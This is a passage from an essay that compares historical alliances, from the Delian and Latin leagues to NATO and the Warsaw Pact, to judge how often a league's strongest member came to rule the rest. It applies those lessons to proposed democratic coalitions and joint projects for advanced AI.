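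With so few countries, the correlation depends heavily on which ones are included. It falls to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, the largest and smallest countries, and rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is left out. There is good reason to treat Portugal separately, because it was fighting to keep its colony of Angola and the model predicts that members will spend more on forces that also serve their own purposes. The figures fit the model but are not strong proof of it.

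This is the reverse of the Delian League, where the allies paid and the leader profited. The main difference is whether the leader can make an ally pay or deny it the benefits. The United States could not have left Denmark undefended without helping the Soviet Union, whereas Athens could besiege a city that withheld tribute, or close harbours to it. Like taxes in a state, tribute stopped members from enjoying a common defence without paying for it. An alliance can also change from one kind into the other, because the leader loses less by punishing an ally as the outside threat fades. Athens attacked Thasos only after it had destroyed the main Persian fleet.

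Athens' allies paid it to fight for them, while America's allies let it do much of the work of defending them at its own expense. Both arrangements leave most of the weapons with the leader. A generous leader can therefore make its allies almost as dependent as a greedy one does, although they are better off as long as it stays generous.

### An invited empire

In 1986, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called America's position in Western Europe after 1945 an "empire by invitation", which is the best-known name for the generous kind of leadership. Western European governments asked the United States for economic aid and then for a military guarantee, and it had its own reasons to accept. They feared the Soviet Union and their own weakness more than they feared American influence.

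A state that was invited to lead can still become an imperial ruler. The Greeks who turned to Athens in 478 BC had also invited it to lead, at least in Thucydides' account. But the Western Europeans could still withdraw much of their invitation to the United States, as France did in 1966 when it left NATO's military command without facing any force. By the exit test, American leadership was a hegemony, although Lundestad called it an empire. It is also the best example of leadership that weaker states wanted and gained from, but the Soviet threat gave the United States a strong reason to treat them well.

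### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes leadership of this kind for AI. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He writes that a country even three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to hold the lead together. Members would coordinate their rules, keep advanced chips among themselves, share chip-making machines and intelligence, and defend one another against attacks that use AI.

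Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and the coalition would try to steadily make membership more attractive and staying outside less so. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

The best argument for this plan is that if some state is going to dominate AI, many countries would rather be partners of a democracy than face an authoritarian power alone. De Ste. Croix makes a similar argument about Athens. The plan would also reduce the free riding that Olson and Zeckhauser describe, because the coalition could withhold chips from a member that refused to do its part.

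But a supply that the coalition can withhold also gives power to whoever controls it, as the grain trade did for Athens. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen also applies inside the coalition: if a three-year advantage would make an adversary helpless, it would make an ally helpless too. The United States would start with a clear lead, and sharing chips does not by itself share the AI systems that companies build with them.

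The promise of full authority also has exceptions, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against the abuse of surveillance and autonomous weapons. These good rules concern a state's internal affairs, and Amodei does not say who would decide that a member had broken them. If Washington decided alone, the coalition would have moved some way towards empire by Doyle's standard. Amodei worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to any government or company, and he suggests giving courts an off switch for autonomous weapons, but he proposes no similar check that allies could use against the coalition's leader. He also runs an American company that benefits when export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

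### A shared project

Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and proposes that the allies build the most advanced AI together. States would regulate their own companies, and an international agency would check that they did. Only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A US-led partnership of governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs.

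Cost is part of the case for a joint AI project. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The data centre would need about five gigawatts of power, and the total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that alone. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate, and less open to misuse, than one owned by a single company or country.

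Such a partnership would need a voting rule, and the obvious ones have serious faults. If every member had to agree, any one of them could block a decision, and the United States might lose patience and go ahead alone. If each member had one vote, the allies could outvote the United States, which would be unlikely to accept this while supplying most of the money and chips.

A better rule might give votes in proportion to contributions and set the threshold above the leader's own share. Suppose the United States had 60 per cent of the votes and decisions needed two-thirds. The allies, with 40 per cent, could never outvote it, but it would still need the support of partners with almost 7 per cent. No single ally could block a decision unless it held more than a third of the votes. The rule's weakness is that one friendly ally might be enough to give the United States whatever it wanted. A threshold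 of 75 per cent would require partners with 15 per cent, but it would also make deadlock more likely.

Votes matter little, however, if the leader can keep the machines and ignore the result. Belfield would concentrate training in heavily guarded sites, because a thief who copied a finished system could use it without paying to train it. When he wrote, no company met even the third of five security levels that RAND had defined. If all the sites were in the United States, the allies would depend on its goodwill. Keeping copies of each system in several countries would protect the allies from being cut off, but would also give thieves more places to attack.

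### What would keep the leader's promise

Olson and Zeckhauser's model suggests that a leader will keep some promises more reliably than others, and will go on defending its allies if its own safety depends on theirs. The same reasoning applies to dangers from AI that every country shares. The United States would want Japan to stop terrorists from designing a biological weapon with AI, even if the two governments were on bad terms.

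The same reasoning does not apply to chips or to the use of AI systems. The leader can supply these to one ally and refuse them to another, usually losing little by doing so. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreigners in general, including people in friendly countries, led Anthropic to suspend two of its systems. A promise of protection is therefore easier to believe than a promise of access, and Amodei and Belfield both rely on access to attract members.

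Allies could make the promise of access safer by keeping things the leader could not take back. They could hold chips on their own soil that worked without anyone's continuing approval, and copies of the systems they had helped to pay for. They could also keep control of products the leader needed, such as the machines that make chips. The chips and copies would lose value as better ones appeared, so they would only delay the allies' dependence on the leader. Some safeguards against cheating would also work against the allies. Belfield discusses chips that report their location, which would help inspectors catch smugglers but could also show the leader where its allies kept their computing power.

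The allies would have the best chance of getting such terms before they joined, while the leader still wanted their money, their factories and their support. The Greek cities had the same chance in 478 BC, when Athens needed their ships, but they let Athens set the contributions and appoint the treasurers.

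## How often leagues came under one member, and how long it took

Whether it is wise to join a league with a strong leader depends partly on how often such leaders have ended up ruling the other members. Some people expect shared enforcement to end in rule by the strongest and think this happens to most leagues in time. Others trust rules and rivals and think members can usually prevent it. A full list of leagues and their outcomes would help settle the matter, but nobody seems to have compiled one. Political scientists have catalogued formal alliances since 1815 in some detail, but they did not design those lists to show whether one member later came to govern the rest. The lists also start too late for Athens, Rome and most of the other disputed cases.

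Counting only famous leagues can exaggerate how often leagues came under one member. Historians write about the Delian League because it became an empire that built the Parthenon and fought Sparta. A league that patrolled a coast for sixty years and then stopped meeting may have left only an inscription or two. Suppose that 100 leagues existed, of which 20 came under their strongest member and 80 broke up or faded away. If historians write about 18 of the 20 but only 8 of the 80, then 18 of the 26 leagues a reader comes across, or 69 per cent, will have come under their strongest member, although the true share is 20 per cent.

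Later writers may also miss a takeover when the leader absorbed its allies quickly and completely, because they treat the result as a single country and forget the alliance that came first. This error is probably smaller than the omission of defunct alliances, because empires tend to leave more records, but nobody can measure either error without a list of leagues.

### Evidence from whole systems of states

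The nearest thing to a systematic count covers whole systems of states, in which each state has to take account of what the others do. According to balance-of-power theory, no state should come to dominate such a system, because the others will stop it in time. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked this claim against eight case studies from outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years.

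*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) presents the studies at book length. It covers the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors looked beyond Europe because scholars had drawn nearly all their ideas about the balance of power from modern European history, and European evidence alone cannot show that those ideas hold everywhere else.

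In these cases, they write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They use "hegemony" in Doyle's sense, so some of the dominant states in their sample were not imperial rulers. The finding is still strong evidence against the idea that threatened states reliably hold back a leading state.

Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations for such failures. Threatened states tend to leave the fighting to one another, and those far from the danger may even join a rising power for a share of the gains. Governments also misjudge which neighbour will become the real threat, and may clear the way for a new leader by fighting the old one. The rising power can make these problems worse by bribing some opponents and attacking the rest one at a time. If it governs conquered land well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it, each conquest makes the next easier.

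They also discuss two obstacles to expansion that can keep a balance in place. An expanding power may run into new states beyond the edge of the old system, as happened in Europe with Russia and later the United States. Peoples with strong local loyalties are also hard to hold down and revolt often. Neither obstacle requires the threatened states to agree on a common plan and keep to it.

The eight cases are not a random sample. Wohlforth and his co-authors answered this objection by pointing out that the theory is meant to hold in all periods, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. That is a good reply to a universal claim, but the eight cases still cannot show how often balancing fails. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarised his review of four books on the subject. He concluded that the evidence ruled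 out the stronger versions of the theory, but that a weaker version might survive if it held only that states feel pressure to balance, without predicting that a balance will result.

The share of time spent under each distribution of power is available for one of the oldest known systems of states. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson classified how power was distributed among Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, the Hittites and their neighbours at ten-year intervals, giving 81 observations.

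| Distribution of power | Observations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than three great powers | 36 | 44.4% |
| Three great powers | 15 | 18.5% |
| Two great powers | 6 | 7.4% |
| One great power that most others did not follow | 21 | 25.9% |
| One great power that the others did follow | 3 | 3.7% |
| A single empire over the whole system | 0 | 0% |

One state dominated all the others in 24 of the 81 observations, or about 30 per cent. Those 24 fall into eight separate spells, the longest of which lasted about half a century. Domination was therefore common in this system but did not last, which at first sight supports the view that rivals will restrain a leader.

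Wilkinson found that most rising powers met no coalition, and that the coalitions that did form were often late and always failed. Weaker states regained their freedom mainly because the strongest state became unable or unwilling to hold them. Several of Assyria's periods of supremacy ended in civil war, and Egypt twice lost its lead when its rulers turned to affairs at home.

These figures are less certain than they appear. Egyptologists disagree about many dates, and much of the evidence is kings' boasts about their victories. When a state disappeared from the records for a time, Wilkinson had to judge whether it had collapsed or was at peace.

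Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, applied the same categories to East Asia at 25-year intervals and got different results. East Asia went through several long periods, each with its own fairly stable pattern. The results do not support the idea that any one arrangement, whether several great powers, a hegemon or an empire, is normal for a system. Hegemony was usual in the early centuries of Zhou rule in China, while several powers usually competed during the five centuries after the Zhou lost their capital in 771 BC.

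### Why this is only indirect evidence about leagues

A whole system can come under one state without a league. Assyria conquered many states that had never pooled their forces with it. A league can also become an empire while the wider system still has several great powers. In 430 BC Athens ruled most of its former allies, including Thasos, but Sparta and Persia remained independent, so a count of systems would record a balance for that year.

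Kaufman and colleagues found no important international organisations in the ancient world, so they did not examine whether institutions restrained the strongest states. Their conclusions therefore leave out the rules and councils that a league's members might rely on. Their finding seems too sweeping, because the Delian League had a common congress and treasury.

Their evidence is most relevant to whether threatened states combine in time. League members have some advantages over the kingdoms that faced Assyria, since they already meet regularly and know one another's forces. But their leader attends the same meetings and may command their fleet. The comparison is closest for a league that includes every major power, because such a league is almost a whole system.

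### Two leagues whose leaders took over

Sparta led its allies for about a century before it began to treat them much as Athens had treated its own. The Peloponnesian League grew out of separate treaties that Sparta made with its neighbours in the sixth century BC. The allies won a say in the league by abandoning a Spartan invasion of Athenian territory in about 506, when Corinth turned back and the others followed. After that, Sparta consulted a congress in which each ally had one vote before taking them all to war.

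The Peloponnesian League had no regular tribute, and the allies kept their own armies. Sparta was the strongest member but not stronger than the rest combined. At Plataea in 479 BC, it supplied 10,000 of the 38,700 heavy infantry that Herodotus lists, about a quarter, though that total includes Athenians and other Greeks from outside the league.

For most of the fifth century, a member could leave Sparta's league and survive. When Sparta made peace with Athens in 421, Corinth, Mantinea and Elis joined Sparta's old rival Argos. Corinth soon returned voluntarily. Mantinea returned only after Sparta won a battle nearby in 418, and Elis stayed out for about twenty years.

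The defeat of Athens in 404 removed the main power an unhappy ally of Sparta could turn to. Within a few years Sparta had attacked Elis and made it give up its dependent towns. In 385 it besieged Mantinea, pulled down the walls and broke the city into villages. Three years later the league began to let its members pay money instead of sending soldiers, as Athens had let its allies pay instead of sending ships. Thebes ended Spartan supremacy at the battle of Leuctra in 371, and the league dissolved soon afterwards.

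This is some of the best evidence that a rival power outside a league protects the league's weaker members, because the leader and most of the allies were the same before and after 404. But Sparta's position had changed in more ways than the loss of its rival, since by the end of the war it also had a fleet, garrisons overseas and a large income from the cities it had taken from Athens.

The Aztec Triple Alliance took a little less time to come under one member. In about 1428, three cities in the Valley of Mexico, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, defeated the city that had dominated the region and agreed to make war together. According to later accounts, Tenochtitlan and Texcoco each received two-fifths of the tribute from conquered towns, and Tlacopan received one-fifth. If those shares reflected their power, no city was stronger than the other two combined.

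Tenochtitlan took the lead in war and grew faster than its partners. When the king of Texcoco died in 1515, Moctezuma II of Tenochtitlan helped his nephew take the throne. By Doyle's standard, choosing an ally's ruler is an imperial act. A rival claimant rebelled and later joined the Spaniards who destroyed Tenochtitlan in 1521, which suggests that Texcoco's losing faction resented Moctezuma's interference.

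Nearly all the written accounts of the alliance date from after the Spanish conquest, and some of the chroniclers were descendants of Texcoco's kings, who had reason to exaggerate their city's former standing. If the three cities were never close to equal, Tenochtitlan had less to take over than these accounts suggest. The cities also allied partly to conquer other towns, so their alliance is a doubtful guide to a league meant for mutual restraint.

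### Leagues that their strongest member did not take over

The Hanseatic League, an association of north German trading towns, lasted for centuries and then faded. Lübeck usually led it and hosted most of its assemblies, including the first general one in 1356. The league had no standing army, fleet or treasury. When the towns went to war with Denmark in 1367, they paid for it with a temporary toll on their own trade.

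The Hanseatic towns punished an offending member by shutting it out of their trading privileges. They shut out Cologne in 1471, after it broke with them during a conflict with England, and readmitted it five years later. Lübeck could not have enforced the penalty without the other towns' cooperation, and taking part did not make it much stronger.

Princes gradually brought many of the Hanseatic League's member towns under their control, and Dutch and English merchants took much of the towns' trade. Only nine towns sent envoys to the last assembly, in 1669. The lack of a common force had kept Lübeck from ruling the other members, but it also left the towns with little protection against the princes.

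The Dutch Republic had a much more dominant member, Holland. The provinces formed a union in 1579 during their revolt against Spain, and by the early seventeenth century Holland was paying about 58 per cent of the common budget. But it had only one of the seven votes in the States General, the assembly of the provinces, and decisions on war, peace and new taxes needed unanimous consent. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a member that strong would rule alone under majority rule. Holland did not do so in more than two centuries, and a French invasion ended the republic in 1795.

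Holland had less power to coerce the other provinces than its share of the budget suggests. The army's commander was usually the stadtholder, a governor from the House of Orange who often had the support of the smaller provinces. In 1650, after Holland dismissed some of the troops it was paying for, the stadtholder William II arrested several of its politicians and sent soldiers from the common army against Amsterdam, which gave way.

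Holland was also seldom united. Eighteen towns and the nobility each had a vote in its assembly, so it often did not behave like the single player the model requires. When Holland agreed on a policy, it could lead the other provinces. William died a few months after the march on Amsterdam, and most of the provinces left his office vacant. For much of the next two decades, Holland's chief official, Johan de Witt, largely directed the republic's foreign policy. That was close to hegemony, but Holland did not govern the other provinces.

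The naval limits agreed at Washington in 1922 are the closest of these cases in purpose to limits on AI. They allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, so the two largest navies each had about 31 per cent of the total. The five states set up no common force, fund or inspectorate. Each relied on its own intelligence to check on the others, which was easier because battleships were hard to hide.

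Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. No other member used force to keep it in. Japan was the third-strongest naval power and had more to fear from an unlimited naval race than the United States did. In 1940 the American Congress approved expanding the navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. The first state to abandon a limit is therefore not always the one most likely to win without it. Japanese leaders resented their lower quota and either misjudged or accepted what would follow.

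No member took over this arrangement, but it had little to take over. It also lasted only 14 years, less time than many leaders needed to gain control of leagues with treasuries and fleets.

Leadership of a league can also pass to another member before any leader can consolidate it. From about 700 BC, states in the Yellow River basin allied against Chu, a large kingdom to their south. The leader could call meetings, arbitrate disputes and authorise interventions. Wilkinson reports that different states held this position at different times, and that none of them gained control of the whole system. Whenever Chu became weaker or less aggressive, the alliance weakened or dissolved. For much of this time, its members had more to fear from Chu than from their own leader. Qin eventually conquered them all in the third century BC, through a series of wars long after the alliance had gone.

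### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The exit test gives opposite results for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe. The two are the closest to a matched pair among the cases here, because they faced each other in the same decades and each had one member far stronger than the rest. When France left NATO's integrated command in 1966, it also told the United States to remove its troops and bases from French soil, and the Americans complied within about a year. On 1 November 1956 the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Three days later, Soviet troops attacked Budapest. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the uprising and its suppression, and the new government later executed the former prime minister, Imre Nagy.

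The two cases are only partly comparable. France left NATO's joint military command but remained bound by the treaty, whereas Hungary was leaving its alliance and allowing rival political parties. Soviet leaders decided on 31 October to invade, the day before Hungary announced its withdrawal, so they were probably reacting more to the collapse of communist rule than to the loss of a member.

The Soviet Union's treatment of its other allies supports that reading. Romania refused to take part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and went unpunished. Albania left the pact the same year and was not attacked either, though it shared no border with any other member. Czechoslovakia had promised to stay in the pact, but the Soviet Union invaded it anyway because its reforms threatened one-party rule. The Soviet Union cared more about who governed its allies than about their formal membership,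 so the exit test alone would have missed its coercion of Czechoslovakia.

The Warsaw Pact did not turn into an empire, either. Soviet forces had helped to put communist governments in power across most of Eastern Europe before the pact existed, and the 1955 treaty formalized that control as an alliance. The pact shows that an empire can look like a league on paper, so it can't be used to estimate how long a real league takes to become an empire.

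The United States treated some of its allies more harshly than it treated France. From 1947 it had a defence treaty with most Latin American states, but it helped to overthrow the government of one of them, Guatemala, in 1954, and sent more than 20,000 troops to another, the Dominican Republic, in 1965. American democracy therefore cannot fully explain France's freedom. Western Europe was richer and better armed than Latin America, and more important in the contest with the Soviet Union, so the United States had more to lose by using force there.

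### Ten leagues compared

The table below covers the cases above, plus Athens and two leagues that came under Rome and Prussia. The measures of power differ because no single measure exists for all ten cases. For leagues that were not taken over, the last column shows how long they lasted, or have lasted so far.

| League | Strongest member's share of power | Who held force and funds | Members that left or tried to | Outcome | Years |
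|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League | Athens: largest fleet | Mostly Athens | Besieged and disarmed | Empire | 13 to 54, depending on the sign |
| Peloponnesian League | Sparta: about a quarter of the infantry at Plataea | Members kept their armies | Some left safely before 404 BC; Sparta attacked them later | Close to empire after 404 BC | About 100 |
| Latin League | Rome: largest city, exact share unknown | Members kept their armies | Defeated in war | Rome dissolved it | About 155 |
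| Triple Alliance | Tenochtitlan: two-fifths of the tribute | Cities kept their armies and divided the tribute | No clear case | Tenochtitlan in control | About 87 |
| North German Confederation | Prussia: about four-fifths of the population | Prussia's king commanded; common budget | No attempt | German Empire under Prussia's king | 4 |
| Hanseatic League | Lübeck: leading town, share unknown | Individual towns | Offenders lost trading privileges | Faded | 313 |
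| Dutch Republic | Holland: about 58% of the budget | Provinces paid; the stadtholder usually commanded | No province left for good | French conquest | 216 |
| Washington naval limits | United States and Britain: 31% of tonnage each | Each state | Japan left freely | Lapsed | 14 |
| NATO | United States: about 71% of military spending in 1964 | Members pay for their own forces; an American commands | France left the command freely | Still an alliance | 77 so far |
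| Warsaw Pact | Soviet Union: all the nuclear weapons | Soviet commanders | Hungary invaded; Albania left freely | Dissolved | Under Soviet control from the start |

Five of the ten leagues came under their strongest member, four did not, and the Warsaw Pact was under its leader's control from the start. These proportions can't be used to estimate how often this happens to leagues in general, because the ten were chosen for being well known or for making a useful contrast.

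The strongest member's share of power is a poor guide to which leagues came under one member. Holland and the United States each had more than half of their league's resources by the measures in the table but did not take over, while Sparta and Tenochtitlan did so with much smaller shares. A large share probably still matters, but the figures mix soldiers, money, ships and population, and a province that pays for an army it does not command is weaker than its budget suggests.

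Control over force and money fits the cases somewhat better. The strongest member did not control both the common forces and the funds in any of the four leagues that did not come under one member. Holland had the money but did not command the forces, and an American general commands NATO's forces in Europe but cannot spend the other members' defence budgets. The allies of Sparta and Rome had separate armies and still lost much of their independence, so separate armies were not enough by themselves.

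How leagues treated departing members matches the outcomes most closely, but this is partly circular. Using force to keep members in is part of what makes a league an empire, so it is not independent evidence of what causes the change. Sparta's behaviour before and after 404 is more useful because it suggests that something outside the league changed what members could safely do.

### How long a takeover takes

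The five takeovers lasted between 4 and about 155 years, depending partly on the starting point chosen. Prussia's took four years if counted from the founding of the North German Confederation in 1867, but 37 if counted from the customs union of 1834, through which Prussia had already drawn many German states into its economy. For Athens, the length depends on whether one dates the takeover by Thasos or by the appeals from Chalcis.

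A league that has not yet come under its leader may still do so. NATO, at 77, is younger than the Peloponnesian League, the Latin League and the Triple Alliance were when their leaders took over. Its record shows only that a takeover would take more than 77 years. The Washington limits provide even less evidence, because they ended after 14 years for a reason other than a takeover.

Adding up the years each league was at risk is one way to use such incomplete records. Without the Warsaw Pact, and using the latest date for Athens, the total for the other nine leagues is about 1,020 years. There were five takeovers in that time, or one for every 204 years at risk. If the risk were the same every year, a new league would have about a 22 per cent chance of coming under its strongest member's control within 50 years.

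That figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Without the Hanseatic League, which accounts for almost a third of the total years, it rises to 30 per cent. If historians have overlooked ten other leagues that each lasted 60 years without a takeover, it falls to 14 per cent. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because payments and conquests can strengthen a leader year after year. Still, the calculation shows why "half of these leagues became empires" can be a misleading description of the same cases, since many of the leagues survived for generations.

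### What a proper count would need

To build a better dataset, researchers would have to choose leagues by how they began, whatever became of them later. They could take one region and period and include every alliance that set up a common council, fund or force, even if only one inscription mentions it. Greece would be a reasonable place to start, because its cities formed many leagues and left an unusually large number of decrees.

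For each league, the dataset would need the members' power at the founding and at regular intervals afterwards. The leader's power at its peak is of little use for predicting takeovers, since a successful takeover makes the leader stronger. The dataset would also need a separate date for each of the five signs, so that readers who define empire differently could use the same data. Two people could assign those dates independently to show how often the evidence is too ambiguous for them to agree.

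The record of departures should include members that left, members that fought, members that threatened to leave and won concessions, and members that wanted to leave but never dared. The last group is hard to find, but leaving it out would make the most tightly controlled leagues look peaceful.

Some leagues should not count as fully separate evidence. Sparta copied some of Athens' methods after defeating it, and the United States led alliances in Europe and Latin America at the same time. Comparing several leagues under one leader could still help separate the effects of the leader's character from those of its allies' bargaining power.

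With even a few dozen well-documented leagues, researchers could check whether members that kept their own armies stayed independent longer than members that paid money instead, and whether written limits on the leader made any difference once its rivals were gone.

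## Whether allied armies or a written charter protect the weaker members

Until someone counts the cases, the best evidence on two safeguards that weaker members often want, their own armies and a written charter, comes from a few well-documented examples. Rome's allies in Italy kept their armies for about four centuries. Athens gave the members of its second league, founded in 378 BC, a list of things it would not do to them. The German states that came under Prussia had armies, treaties and votes, but the constitution that united them made Prussia's lead permanent.

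### Rome and the Latins

Rome's first important league was with the Latins, who lived in some thirty towns around it and spoke the same language. Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, quotes their treaty of 493 BC as recorded by Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian who wrote more than four centuries later. Rome and the Latins agreed to keep the peace for as long as heaven and earth lasted, to help each other in war with all their forces, and to share the spoils equally. Any change to the terms needed the consent of the Romans and of all the Latins.

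The treaty made equal partners of Rome, a single city, and a league of thirty cities. If equal shares meant half each, Rome took half the spoils though it held about a third of the land. Dionysius's version of the treaty also doesn't specify who would command the joint army or decide when it fought.

The land figures come from the historian Walter Scheidel's chapter *Ancient Mediterranean City-State Empires*, which traces how Athens, Carthage and Rome built empires out of alliances with neighbouring cities. Heller reproduces the part on Rome in *Walter Scheidel, The Origins of the Roman Empire*. In about 500 BC Rome had 800 to 900 square kilometres and perhaps 35,000 people. No other Latin town was as large, but together the others held about twice as much land as Rome, so it had little room to expand at their expense. Instead it led them against raiders from the Apennine mountains, and colonists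 from Rome and the allied towns settled the captured land.

Rome escaped this constraint by growing outside the league. In 396 BC, by the traditional date, it conquered the nearby Etruscan city of Veii and almost doubled its territory to 1,600 square kilometres, as much as all its Latin allies had between them. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a member stronger than all the others combined no longer needs a partner under majority rule. Land is only a rough measure of military strength, but the shift was large. The Latins had as many soldiers as before, and those soldiers now protected them much less against Rome.

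The Latins stayed allied with Rome at first. Gauls sacked the city a few years later, and Scheidel thinks the shock made exposed Italian towns more willing to let a leader coordinate their defence. Later in the century, the Latins had more reason to fear Rome than to fear the Volsci, the southern neighbours the alliance had been fighting. By 340 the Latins had stopped sending troops and were fighting their own wars.

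In Livy's *The History of Rome*, a Latin leader named Annius tells his countrymen that they supply half of Rome's military strength and ought to have half the government. He then goes to Rome and demands that Latins hold half the seats in the senate and one of the two consulships, the offices that headed the state and commanded its armies. One of the consuls replies that if the senate agrees, he will come in with a sword and kill every Latin he finds there. Livy wrote some three centuries later, after Italian allies had fought another war with Rome and won citizenship, so he may have borrowed the demand from that war. Still, allies who provide half an army can plausibly threaten to withhold their troops.

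The threat failed partly because Rome found other soldiers. Outside powers can help a leader against its allies as well as help the allies against their leader. The Samnites, a mountain people who had just fought a war against Rome, joined the Roman side because the Latins had invaded their land. The Latins had help from Campania and the Volsci, and Livy says their army matched Rome's in language, weapons and organisation, but Rome had won by 338.

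In Livy's city-by-city account of the settlement, Rome gave citizenship to Lanuvium and several other towns. It pulled down the walls of Velitrae and deported its senate, took the warships of Antium, and confiscated land from Tibur and Praeneste. The remaining Latin towns kept their soldiers but lost the right to trade with one another, intermarry, or hold common councils, so they could no longer meet to decide how to use those soldiers.

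### Two hundred separate treaties

After 338 BC Rome made a separate treaty with each community instead of dealing with a league, and by 225 BC it had about 200 allies across Italy. Scheidel puts their combined population at 2 million, against some 900,000 Roman citizens. The average ally therefore had about 10,000 people, and Rome was about ninety times as large.

On these figures Rome had 31 per cent of the total population in 225 BC, close to its share of Latin land in 500 BC. Devereaux puts the citizens' share at roughly 40 per cent. By either estimate the allies together were larger than Rome, as the Latins had been in 500. But by 225 the allies had no common council in which to agree on a revolt, and a community of 10,000 that rebelled alone would have lost.

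The allies gave up their own foreign policy and sent soldiers whenever Rome asked. Rome went to war without consulting them. In the third and second centuries they supplied more than half the men in Roman armies. They also equipped and paid these men and provided their junior officers, but Roman generals held overall command. In return Rome defended the allies, left their laws and governments alone, and rarely kept garrisons or officials in their towns. By Doyle's standard this was a hegemony in almost every respect, the main exception being that an ally could not leave.

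Rome collected no regular tribute from its allies, but they still helped pay for its wars. The historian Nathan Rosenstein argues that most of Rome's wars up to the early second century cost more than they brought in, at least in the short run. Taxes on Roman citizens and similar taxes that the allies raised to pay their own contingents covered most of the cost. Each ally's money went to its own men under its own officers, so Rome could not use it to replace them with a force that answered only to Rome, as Athens had been able to do with the money its allies paid in place of military service.

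According to Scheidel, the allies were willing to fight because Rome collected no tribute from its subject cities. Without that income, Romans and allies could profit from the system only by attacking somebody else. A city that Rome had just defeated could expect to share the plunder when Rome defeated the next. Scheidel repeats a comparison of the system to a pyramid scheme, because it needed a steady supply of new enemies. Devereaux quotes the historian Tim Cornell, who similarly described Rome as running a criminal operation that compensated its victims "by enrolling them in the gang".

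Allied soldiers usually received the same share of the spoils per man as Romans did, and some allies obtained conquered land. Livy records one commander who gave the allies only half as much as the Romans. They marched in silence in his victory parade, though soldiers normally sang rude songs.

If Rosenstein is right about the costs, plunder cannot be the whole explanation. A soldier might come home richer from a war that had left his town's taxpayers poorer, so plunder probably did more to keep recruits willing than to make the alliance profitable for each city. Devereaux adds protection as a motive. Rome protected its allies from invaders and, to some extent, local elites from their own people. It also protected small communities from larger neighbors, which many of them feared more than they feared Rome.

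Those local fears mattered when the allies had their best opportunity to leave. The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae two years later. Capua, the strongest city in Campania, and much of southern Italy joined him. Devereaux cites Michael Fronda's argument that such revolts made the remaining allies more loyal, because Capua's weaker neighbours wanted Rome to protect them from it. Rome recaptured Capua in 211 and abolished its self-government. Capua had its own troops and a powerful outside ally, but lost because most of Rome's other allies kept fighting for it.

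### The Social War

In 91 BC many of Rome's allies rebelled together in what historians call the Social War, from *socii*, Latin for allies. Roman politicians had tried and failed to make the allies citizens since 125 BC, when Marcus Fulvius Flaccus made the first known proposal. The revolt followed the assassination of Marcus Livius Drusus, the last of these politicians.

Bradley, in *State formation and the Social War*, describes a rebellion centred in the mountains of central and southern Italy, among peoples such as the Marsi and the Samnites. The Latins mostly stayed loyal, the Greek cities kept out, and some towns joined only because the rebels forced them. The two sides knew each other well from fighting in the same armies. When a Roman force met the rebel commander Vettius Scato in 90 BC, soldiers recognised friends and relatives in the opposite ranks and preferred to talk.

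The rebels chose a common capital, Corfinium, and set up a senate there, the kind of shared council that Rome had forbidden to the Latin towns in 338 BC. Rome did better in the fighting but made the main concession, which was citizenship. A law of 90 BC offered it to allies who had stayed loyal, and within a few years Rome had extended it to nearly all of Italy south of the Po.

Whether the allies won depends on what they wanted. In an eyewitness account of a meeting between Scato and a Roman general, Cicero recorded that the allies hoped "to be received as members" of the Roman state. Bradley finds this credible because it fits the earlier campaigns for citizenship. Another speech of the time accuses the allies of planning to destroy Rome, but it was part of an attack on their supposed Roman sympathisers. Henrik Mouritsen and others doubt that citizenship was the common goal, and some rebels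 certainly hoped for independence. Bradley thinks aims varied between and within communities.

The offer of citizenship served Rome well whether the allies had revolted to join it or to leave it. Rome rewarded loyal allies first, which gave the undecided a reason not to join the revolt. Allies who wanted citizenship received it, and those who wanted independence lost most of their partners.

Citizenship gave Italians legal protection against Roman officials and let their leading families compete for office, but it gave most Italians little control over policy. Citizens had to vote in person in Rome, and Scheidel points out that without elected representatives this shut out a growing majority. The Romans also tried at first to put the new citizens into a few voting districts, where their votes would seldom decide the outcome.

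Because the Italian allies had their own armies, Rome treated them much better than Athens had treated its allies. They paid no tribute, had few garrisons, shared in the gains of conquest and, after one very bloody war, became Roman citizens. But for more than two centuries, even with their armies, they had no say in when they fought and no right to leave the alliance. Rome treated them well mostly because it needed their soldiers. It feared them less, since they could threaten Rome only if many communities rebelled at once.

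### A charter for Athens' second league

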